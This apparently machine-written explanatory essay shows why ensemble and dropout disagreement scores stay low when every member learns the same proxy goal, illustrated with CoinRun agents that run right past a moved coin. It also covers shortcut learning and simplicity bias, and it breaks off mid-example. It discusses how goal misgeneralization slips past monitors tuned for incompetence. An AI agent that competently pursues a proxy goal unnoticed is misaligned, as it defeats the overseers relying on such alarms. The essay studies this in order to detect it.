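# Why ensemble and dropout uncertainty stay silent when every model learns the same proxy goal

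## Proxy goals, shortcuts and uncertainty estimates

CoinRun is a platform video game used to train artificial agents and test them on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) made the game a standard example of a trained system learning the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with varying layouts, so memorising a route was no use. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents mostly ignored it, except when they happened to bump into it, and went on to the end of the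 level as skilfully as before.

The designers correctly rewarded the intended goal, which was reaching the coin. Agents received 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for reaching the wall. But on the training levels, going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same score as reaching the coin, and the agents learned to go right. Going right was a proxy goal, meaning a goal that differs from the intended one but earns the same reward in training.

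Designers would like a warning when this happens. One popular method is to collect predictions from several models, or several predictions from one model, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) into a choice of action. Langosco and colleagues used a common type of training method called actor-critic, in which the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation. Training uses that estimate to evaluate the actor's choices. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned slightly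 different proxies.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. In a capability failure, the agent dies, gets stuck or otherwise does nothing useful. Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure in their slides with a CoinRun agent whose view of the screen they corrupted by changing the contrast.

The formal version of this distinction compares whether the agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a rule for reacting to its surroundings with no goal behind it. If the reward is low and the goal explanation fits better, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where they could compute both fits. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, as was a path to the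 correct goal, while a mostly random walk was rated goal-directed with probability 0.07. The measure can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing a goal, but the reward is needed to tell whether that goal is the right one. Someone watching a CoinRun agent without knowing about the coin has roughly the same limitation.

Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. Goal misgeneralization is also harder to detect, because a monitor that looks for incompetent behavior will miss it.

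### Shortcuts and underspecification

Image classifiers go wrong in much the same way as agents that learn a proxy goal, though they pursue no goals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that didn't, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

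Location was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in deployment. A shortcut is the classifier's counterpart of a proxy goal. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues stress that no network could have worked out from its training pictures that shape was the intended feature, even though most people would find that obvious.

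This is a case of underspecification, in which several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. Researchers already knew of it in various forms when D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how common it is in practical systems, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They repeatedly trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The resulting models scored about equally on new data like the training data, but their scores varied on "stress tests" that examined them under other conditions.

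Copies of the model that differed only in their random seed often diverged, and could end up with different shortcuts. If the training data simply rewarded a bad feature more than a good one, every copy should have the same defect.

Probably the best reason to trust disagreement between models is that if repeated training lands on different solutions, comparing them shows what the data left open. Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun as underspecified too, yet their agents misgeneralized consistently across several random seeds. Even when several solutions fit the data, as they do in any underspecified task, training five times won't necessarily find more than one.

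### Uncertainty and two ways to estimate it

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more or better data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about the next coin toss is aleatoric, because studying more tosses does not help predict it. Someone who speaks no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail may also see the odds as fifty-fifty, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle the question.

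In CoinRun, uncertainty about whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level is epistemic, because levels with the coin elsewhere would resolve it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, repeats the usual expectation that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. But in CoinRun the kind of data matters more than the amount, because another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would fit both goals equally well.

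Researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field uses the two terms incoherently and attaches several distinct mathematical quantities to each. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give an example in *Position*. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. Other researchers define it by distance from the training data, which the example does not specify.

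A designer worried about proxy goals wants to know whether some other goal would have fitted the training data just as well. That is a question about all the models that could fit the data, whereas ensembles and dropout measure disagreement only among the models that training produced.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the standard recipe, which uses five networks by default. Each starts with its own random weights and trains on the examples in its own random order, and the ensemble averages their predictions. An older technique gives each member a different random sample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried that and got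 worse results, so they train every member on all the data. If the coin in CoinRun is at the right-hand wall in every training level, then all five members train only on such levels, and none learns anything that could correct the others.

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and was originally meant to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on after training. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and measures how far the answers spread. In one of the paper's tests, networks trained on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii had to predict values far beyond the period of the data. Used in the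 ordinary way, a network gave a senseless figure with full confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout the figure was still senseless, but it came with a wide spread, which is meant to flag a wrong answer rather than correct it.

A disagreement score is any number computed from how much such predictions differ. The case for using one as an alarm is roughly that training pushes all the models towards the same answers on the training data, but nothing does so elsewhere. They should therefore disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and that disagreement can trigger a stop or a call for help. Gal and Ghahramani imagine a post office whose letter-sorting system passes doubtful zip codes to a human.

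*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses the idea to train robots by imitation. An ensemble learns to copy an expert, and the variance of its proposed actions measures its "doubt". The expert takes over when the doubt passes a threshold or when the ensemble's action strays too far from the expert's own. The reasoning is that experts keep well away from danger, so a state unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be close to it. On a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, the method was safer and learned better than earlier ones of its type. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to CoinRun, with an agent that asks a supervisor for help when it is unsure.

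*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a method that penalises a learner for entering states where an ensemble of imitators disagrees. The method still assumes that the imitators' variance is small on demonstrated states and larger elsewhere. For one class of learners, the variance often stayed under the threshold, and the learner collected its bonus almost everywhere. The experiments link this to how the learner represents its actions, which is a different problem from a shared proxy, but they show that an ensemble's variance can stay low where its designers expected it to rise.

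### Conflict inputs and shortcut-absent inputs

Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees. A pendulum swinging in a region that no demonstration visited is entirely unfamiliar. A CoinRun level with a moved coin still has the same walls, enemies and style of graphics as the training levels. For an ensemble whose members rely on a shortcut, the important thing is whether the shortcut is still there.

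In a conflict input, the proxy and the intended goal are both present but lead to different answers. A shortcut-absent input lacks the feature the models rely on. In the stars-and-moons example, a star in a corner where only moons appeared in training is a conflict input, and a star in the centre of the picture is a shortcut-absent one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing for shortcuts with "cue conflict" images, such as pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Standard networks classify one such picture, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an elephant.

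Suppose that five networks have all learned to classify by location, and that they are tested on two pictures unlike any in the training set. One shows the star in the centre, where the shared rule doesn't determine an answer, so each network's output depends on accidents of its own training. There is a fair chance that the outputs differ and trigger the alarm. The other shows the star in the moons' corner, where the shared rule gives a clear answer. All five networks wrongly output "moon", and the disagreement score is close to zero.

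The moved coin is sometimes the same kind of case as the star in the wrong corner, where the two goals conflict. If the coin is further along the agent's path, both goals lead the agent right. They conflict when the coin is on a ledge overhead or just behind the agent, and the way to the right is open. A case where the shortcut is absent is harder to find in CoinRun, because the agent can nearly always go further right. The closest is when the agent is already against the end wall, with no coin in sight and the level still running.

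Similar experiments can therefore support opposite conclusions. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) trained ensembles on images of handwritten digits coloured according to the correct answer, then tested them on digits without the colour. The members disagreed strongly, which seems to show that disagreement can warn of a shortcut. But this was a shortcut-absent test, and the paper allows that shortcut learning may produce no disagreement at all if every member learns the same shortcut. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the wall could easily all learn "go right", in which case an ensemble of them might give no warning.

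## What a disagreement score measures and what it cannot

Suppose five CoinRun agents see the same screen, and each assigns a probability to every possible action. A disagreement score averages those probabilities and measures, as a single number, how far the agents are from the average. The calculation doesn't use the correct action, so nobody has to label the input, but this also means the score can't show whether the agents agree on the correct action.

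### Variance and mutual information

The simplest score is the variance. If M members give an action the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and their average is p̄, then

variance = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M

The other common score, mutual information, uses entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

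Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693, at fifty-fifty. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. An averaged prediction can be undecided because every member is undecided, or because confident members contradict one another. Subtracting the members' own average entropy leaves only the contradiction:

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

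The name "mutual information" makes sense if one of the ensemble's members is the true model and nobody knows which. Mutual information is then the average amount by which learning which member is true would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Following this interpretation, researchers usually report mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. But the assumption that one member is true fails when they have all learned the same proxy.

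The table works through three cases in which five agents choose between going right and jumping up.

| Probability of going right | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| Three give 0.98, two give 0.02 | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.098 | 0.577 | 0.221 |
| All five give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

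When the agents split three to two, each is as confident as when all five agree, but the mutual information is about 0.58 nats, not far below the maximum. That score would trigger an alarm at almost any threshold.

Five agents that have learned "go right" might each give moving right a probability of 0.98 when the coin is on a ledge overhead and the correct action is to jump. Both disagreement scores would be zero, just as they would be if the coin lay to the right and the agents were correct. The scores would also be zero for five equally undecided agents. A designer could detect that indecision by checking the entropy of the average prediction, but this check would miss the agents that are confidently wrong.

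Disagreement often rises on unfamiliar inputs. In a single test run in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble was trained on one collection of photographs. Its mutual information, a measure of disagreement between its members, was about 3.2 times as high on photographs from another collection as on photographs from the first.

### How disagreement relates to error

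Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error for networks that predict a number. On any input,

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

The spread here is the variance of the members' predictions. A member's error is its difference from the ensemble average plus the average's difference from the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members produces a cross term, which vanishes because the members' differences from their own average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the ensemble's squared error.

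Suppose 1 stands for going right, −1 stands for going back to a coin the agent has passed, and the true value is −1. If all five members predict 1, each has a squared error of 4. The spread is 0, so the ensemble's error is 4 − 0 = 4. If one member predicts −1 instead, the average prediction falls to 0.6 and the members' average error falls to 3.2. The spread rises to 0.64, which gives a warning, and the ensemble's error falls to 3.2 − 0.64 = 2.56. But the spread would also be 0.64 if the true value were 1 and the member that predicts −1 were wrong.

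Two different predictions cannot both equal the true value, so disagreement proves that at least one member is wrong. The members' average error is also at least as large as the spread, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. The ensemble itself may still be right, as when the true value is 0 and two members predict 1 and −1. But agreement puts no upper limit on the error, so a spread of zero is compatible with an error of 0, 4 or a million.

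When the outputs are actions instead of numbers, agents can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, two ways around an obstacle may be equally good.

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote in 1994 that "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error", where "ambiguity" means the spread of the members' predictions. They also noted that the members of a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside the training set.

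One experiment used disagreement to choose training examples for an ensemble of five networks learning a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. At each step, the researchers picked the input with the largest spread in predictions from 800 random candidates and added it to the training set with its correct value. These ensembles generalised better than ones trained on random examples. The method works because a large spread identifies inputs where a label is useful. Using disagreement as an alarm is harder, because designers also take a low score as a sign that all is well. And if every network has learned the same proxy, choosing inputs by their spread will not favour those where the proxy and the intended goal conflict.

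Between these extremes, how closely disagreement follows error has to be measured, and it can change with distance from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five networks that predict how a controlled system will develop and differ only in their seeds. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 close to the training data, but 0.027 when random actions led the system away from it.

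*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) writes out the same identity for yes-or-no questions, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to many other measures of error. Suppose all five agents give going right a probability of 0.98 when the correct action is jumping. Each has a squared error of 0.96 out of a possible 1, and because the spread is zero, averaging their predictions removes none of that error.

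### Bias and the sources of variance

Statisticians split a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Variance is how much the model's predictions would scatter around their average if it were retrained many times with fresh data and random seeds. Bias is the distance from that average to the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that epistemic uncertainty includes both bias and variance, because both come from not knowing the right model. Ensembles and related methods estimate only variance, since measuring bias would require comparing predictions with the truth.

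Their main example is a deep ensemble learning an artificial curve. The curve is complicated on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and simple on the right, where the noise is heavy. Each network predicts both the value and the amount of noise. On the left, regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, prevented the networks from recovering the curve. Their errors were similar, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. Their noise estimates rose instead, because they included these systematic errors. A user would wrongly conclude that the data there were noisy and that collecting more would not help.

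A shared proxy biases every ensemble member in the same way on conflict inputs, where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different outputs. If training tends to favor the feature that is easiest to learn, which is called simplicity bias, every member may make the same error.

CoinRun is probably a harder case than the artificial example, where new data from the left side of the curve would expose the error. Jiménez and colleagues advise assessing bias separately, through held-out data or domain expertise. But held-out CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall would not reveal the error, so someone with domain expertise would have to think of moving the coin.

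*Wrong Together* (2026) shows how outside data can reveal a bias shared by an ensemble of models, which in this case simulate how people in different countries would answer questions. Disagreement among the models flagged errors in the difference between two estimates better than errors in the estimates themselves, perhaps because subtracting one estimate from another cancels a bias common to all the models. Measuring the bias for each question on seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for other countries cut the average error on those other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. Subtracting a bias taken from unrelated questions increased the error.

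Deep ensembles also miss part of the variance, according to Jiménez and colleagues. A trained network depends on both its data sample and its random seed, but the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread reflects only the seeds. The researchers trained networks on 20 freshly drawn datasets, with 10 seeds per dataset, and found that predictions varied more across all these networks than the ensemble's estimate suggested.

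An ordinary deep ensemble trains every model on the same data, so it misses the variation that different data would cause. To measure this variation, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, retrained ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of the data and separated the variation due to the data from the variation due to the seeds. The data variation was smaller than the seed variation in all four of their tasks. It was about 11% as large for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, 30% for the much larger ImageNet, 37% for news articles, and 66% for a skin lesion collection with only 900 training images. The ordinary deep ensemble's estimate was between 84% and 98% of the seed variation. Jain and Bates take this as an explanation of why ensembles work as well as they do.

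So the two groups agree on what deep ensembles capture and differ mainly over how much the omission matters. It hardly matters for a proxy goal, because reweighting or redrawing levels with the coin at the wall only produces more such levels. Jain and Bates's proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is correct and that enough data would single it out. They acknowledge that this assumption can be unrealistic for neural networks, and it fails in CoinRun, where both goals fit the training levels.

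### Estimates as lower bounds

Jiménez and colleagues recommend reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. On that reading, a score of zero does not show that this uncertainty is small.

The bound can also be very loose. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble of independently trained models that predict a robot's movements. For predictions 100 steps ahead, the ensemble's range should have contained the true value about 68% of the time but did so only 15% of the time, and the ensemble was overconfident by a factor of 5.2. An ensemble whose members shared part of their network was roughly twice as overconfident.

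*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example, closely resembling CoinRun, of how models can agree even when the data leave a question open. A hidden coin toss determines the answers in one region, but all the observations come from a second region, where the toss doesn't affect the answers. More observations from the second region never help, while in the simplest version one observation from the first is enough to answer the question.

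In a version with some noise, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on this problem, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training. The networks had all converged on the best available prediction, fifty-fifty. This agreement is less harmful than agreement on a shared proxy, because each network's prediction is visibly uncertain and the entropy of their average remains high.

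Disagreement can also overstate epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that for linear models with more parameters than training examples, the spread depends on the size of the random starting weights. Larger starting weights can push it above the true value by any factor. The advice to read estimates as lower bounds is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, not a theorem. The inequality from Krogh and Vedelsby always holds, but it bounds the members' average error, not epistemic uncertainty.

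### When estimates deserve trust

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that epistemic estimates can still deserve trust in a narrower sense. A single model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is yes 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Hoarau applies a similar test to an ensemble, which is epistemically calibrated if, for every set of probabilities its members give, the average of those probabilities matches the frequency of "yes" among the inputs that receive that set.

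For example, if three members give 0.98 and two give 0.02, the answer should be yes on about 60% of such inputs. If it is, the reported variance of 0.221 equals the members' average squared distance from the actual frequency. If the answer were yes on only 20% of them, that average would be 0.378 and the reported variance would be too low. This is the Krogh-Vedelsby identity again, with the frequency in place of the true value.

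In an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average prediction gives. This follows almost directly from the definition, because calibration requires two groups of inputs with the same average prediction to have the same frequency of "yes", even if their spreads differ. The spread therefore cannot encode a hidden bias. Hoarau presents this impossibility result as complementing the argument of Jiménez and colleagues. Bias prevents anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, but designers can test whether an ensemble's estimates are calibrated, and trust them locally if they are.

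"Locally" means on average over inputs that receive the same predictions, so a locally calibrated ensemble can still be confidently wrong on some of those inputs. Suppose that going right is correct on 98 of every 100 levels, and that the coin is somewhere else on the other two. Five members that each give 0.98 to going right on every level are perfectly calibrated and have a spread of zero, but they are confidently wrong on the two levels where the coin has moved. If the coin later moves on most levels, the predictions may stay at 0.98 even though going right is now correct on fewer than half of them, in which case the ensemble is no longer calibrated either.

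Hoarau's experiments also suggest that calibration depends on how well a model suits its task. On simple artificial data, most of the ensemble and Bayesian methods did well. A Bayesian model that separates classes with a straight boundary was almost perfectly calibrated on this data but among the worst calibrated on CIFAR-10 images, which a straight boundary fits poorly.

### What spread adds to one network's confidence

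A single network's probabilities already indicate some uncertainty, so an ensemble is worth the extra computation as an alarm only if disagreement between its members adds information. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared ordinary test images with images from other sources or with added distortions.

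As expected, the networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but each was also less confident on them. When the individual networks were equally unsure, they disagreed about as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. If this pattern carries over to agents, five agents that are each sure about moving right should disagree little, even on levels unlike any in training.

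Newer studies mostly agree. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small language model stored at different numerical precisions. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.832 with the entropy of the model's answers, so it added little information beyond that entropy. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated reviewers who can check only the most doubtful 10% of an ensemble's decisions. Sorting by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than sorting by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which already includes the disagreement.

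Adding members doesn't solve the problem. In a simple mathematical model, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the extra information the members' scatter gives about errors shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the ensemble. Averaging over more members cancels their individual errors but leaves the error they share, which the scatter doesn't show. The model is idealised and the simulations involve no trained networks, but a shared proxy is an extreme case of an error that averaging doesn't remove.

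There are exceptions. In *Wrong Together*, disagreement was clearly better than entropy at identifying invalid estimates. This may be partly because the ensemble combined language models from several families, rather than copies that differed only in their seeds.

Abe and colleagues also investigated what disagreement measures. By the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, the spread among an ensemble's members is the ensemble's improvement over its average member. For each image, they compared how much combining four small networks improved on a single small network with how much using one larger network did. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and about 0.77 on a shifted set. Disagreement was largest roughly on the images where a larger network would do better.

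In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a version of this for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. When such networks have more than enough capacity to fit their data, the variance of their predictions measures the expected squared gap between one of them and an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. If a larger CoinRun agent trained on the same levels as the small ones also learned to go right, the gap between it and the small agents could be close to zero while all of them ignored the coin.

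## Why separately trained networks learn the same proxy

The CoinRun agents learned the same proxy from different random seeds, even though changing the seed can change how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Simplicity bias probably explains this. When one feature is by far the easiest to learn, networks with different random starts end up with different weights but probably learn the same feature.

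### Measuring how simple a feature is

This explanation would be circular if "easiest" only meant "whatever networks end up learning". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity without using a network. They consider the best possible classifier that uses only that feature, and count the straight pieces needed for its decision boundary, which separates the inputs it puts in different classes. Telling white swans from bears by colour takes something close to a single straight boundary, which fails only on polar bears. Shape is almost perfectly accurate but needs a more complicated boundary.

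Most of the experiments use artificial data in which each input is a list of numbers and each number is a feature. A linear feature is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so one cut separates the classes. A slab feature arranges the classes in alternating bands. A classifier needs two cuts for three bands (positive, negative, positive), four for five bands, and six for seven. In the basic version, each feature predicts the label perfectly by itself, so the features differ only in simplicity and the training data give no reason to prefer one.

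Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the linear feature when trained on the simplest dataset of this kind. The first number in each input is the linear feature, which equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-band slab, which is 0 for every negative example and randomly +1 or −1 for the positive ones. All the other numbers are noise. The network starts from small random weights and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a small number of steps, it classifies new examples almost perfectly using the linear feature, and its weights on the slab feature have hardly moved from their starting values. The weights on the linear feature end up larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of very roughly √d, where d is the length of the input.

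In the first training step, gradient descent changes each weight according to how its input correlates with the label. The linear number always has the same sign as the label, so every example pushes its weight in the same direction. With the slab number, half the positive examples push the weight one way and half push it the other, so the pushes nearly cancel. The negative examples, where the slab number is zero, don't push it at all. A network could still learn the slab if some hidden units came to respond to +1 and others to −1, but the linear feature fits the examples first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) explains that once a network gets an example right, that example produces only very small adjustments, so little remains to make the network learn another feature.

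The training examples and starting weights are drawn at random, and the probability that the theorem holds approaches 1 as the inputs get longer. If almost every random start leads to the linear feature, then all the networks in an ensemble of five will almost certainly learn it.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) later proved a related bias. On a broad class of datasets that a straight boundary can separate, the trained network's output depends on only a small part of the variation in its inputs. This proof, like the earlier one, covers only networks with one hidden layer. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) shows that a shortcut with little enough noise relative to its signal almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples. The shortcut in CoinRun had no noise, because the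 coin was at the wall in every training level.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Shah and colleagues also tested larger networks. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature among the examples, which broke only its connection with the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the harder features at once changed nothing, including the networks' confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and in one test the networks relied on a single linear feature instead of 249 slab features. They had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs, since the same networks used them and reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear feature.

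Shah and colleagues then built a version with pictures, in which each image has a handwritten MNIST digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. In one class the digit is always 0 and the photograph always shows a car; in the other the digit is always 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits are much easier to distinguish. They trained four standard image networks, and all four used only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on the networks' performance, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

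Yunis repeated this experiment with a small four-layer network and tested it on what amount to conflict inputs. Swapping the digit while keeping the photograph and label produced an error rate of nearly 100%, but swapping the photograph instead changed almost nothing. Designers who wanted a car detector would have had a digit detector that was wrong, and probably confident, whenever the two halves conflicted. Shah and colleagues point out that these networks stay highly confident when several harder features contradict the simple one. They warn that methods that use a model's scores to spot unfamiliar inputs, including deep ensembles, may therefore fail.

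Changing the training recipe may not give an ensemble more variety. Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights), four kinds of network unit, dropout during training, and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size, but none of these made the networks use the harder features. Yunis found that Muon, a newer optimizer meant to give less prominent features more influence, doesn't help either. The same features also seem to be simple for different architectures. On the artificial data, Shah and colleagues computed small input changes that cause a trained network to make errors, and these were essentially the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

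In the most telling of these tests, the researchers deliberately biased the starting weights. They trained a network that used only slab features, mixed its weights with random ones, and then trained the mixture on data that also contained a linear feature. If at least half of the mixture was random, the resulting network relied on the linear feature alone. With a larger share of the slab network, the reliance on slabs still fell considerably. An ordinary random seed biases a network far less than this, so it is not surprising that changing the seed has so little effect.

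Networks can learn the simple feature even when it predicts the labels less accurately. In another experiment, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band slab could predict all of them. Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of training settings for each size of network. The best networks still did not use the slabs and got about 95% of new examples right.

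These results come from datasets designed to have a large gap in difficulty between features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that they hold more widely. Their measure also doesn't carry over directly to CoinRun, where the goals are not single numbers. But going right calls for nearly the same behaviour on every screen, whereas reaching the coin requires finding a small object wherever it is, so it seems very plausible that going right is easier to learn.

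### Ensembles with one easy feature and with several

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two artificial datasets. The first had one linear feature and many seven-band slabs. They added noise to the linear feature, so that for half the examples its value fell in a narrow strip around zero and carried no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this feature can reach 75% accuracy, by getting the informative half right and guessing correctly on half of the rest. The slabs had no noise, so a classifier that used them could reach 100%.

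In the second dataset, every feature was a five-band slab, and all were equally simple and reliable. The researchers kept the training set small enough that single networks fitted it too closely and got only about 75% of new examples right, about the same as on the first dataset.

On the data with one easy feature, ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% accuracy. Each network had learned the noisy linear feature, so they all had essentially the same decision boundary and made mistakes on the same examples. On the data with equally easy features, different random starts led the networks to learn different slabs. An ensemble of 5 gained about 15 percentage points over a single network, and an ensemble of 10 gained about 20, because the networks' differing mistakes partly cancelled.

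The experiment measured accuracy, but its results also imply when the networks would disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, two networks that are wrong on exactly the same examples give the same answer on every example. A score that counts differing answers would therefore be zero everywhere, including on the 25% of examples that the ensemble gets wrong. On the second dataset, members that rely on different slabs do contradict one another, so the score would be above zero on some examples.

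An alarm depends on whether training offers one easiest feature or several about equally easy ones, and both cases occur. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) cites an account by Allen-Zhu and Li in which deep ensembles work well because different starts lead networks to different features. That matches the dataset with equal slabs. But Teney and colleagues note that different starts don't always produce significantly different models, and they had to force the models to be independent to find features that ordinary training ignores. Networks trained on data with shortcuts do sometimes split between proxies, but a designer cannot count on it. A single network's accuracy doesn't show which case applies either, since it was about 75% in both of Shah and colleagues' conditions.

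### An illustration with two weights

A model with two weights, invented here purely as an illustration, is small enough to solve exactly. Its input has two numbers. The first, x_p, is what the proxy recommends, and the second, x_g, is what the intended goal recommends. In both cases +1 stands for going right and −1 for going back. The output is

f = w_p·x_p + w_g·x_g

In every training example the proxy and the goal agree, so both numbers are +1 or both are −1, and the correct output is that same number. The model's output is (w_p + w_g) times the correct one, so the only thing it can learn is

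w_p + w_g = 1

The weights (1, 0), which follow the proxy, and (0, 1), which follow the goal, both fit the training data perfectly, and so do (5, −4). On the conflict input (1, −1), the correct answer is −1 and the output is w_p − w_g, a difference that no training example constrains.

An ensemble might miss the conflict because it has too few members. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't have this limitation, because it includes every model that fits the data. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and rules out the weights that contradict the training data. The remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are the posterior. Researchers often treat ensembles and dropout as approximations to the posterior that need less computation.

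Suppose the proxy weight w_p and the goal weight w_g have independent normal priors, N(0, s_p²) and N(0, s_g²). A large scale s makes large weights on that feature plausible before training. A large s_p and a small s_g can therefore represent a proxy that is easier to learn than the goal.

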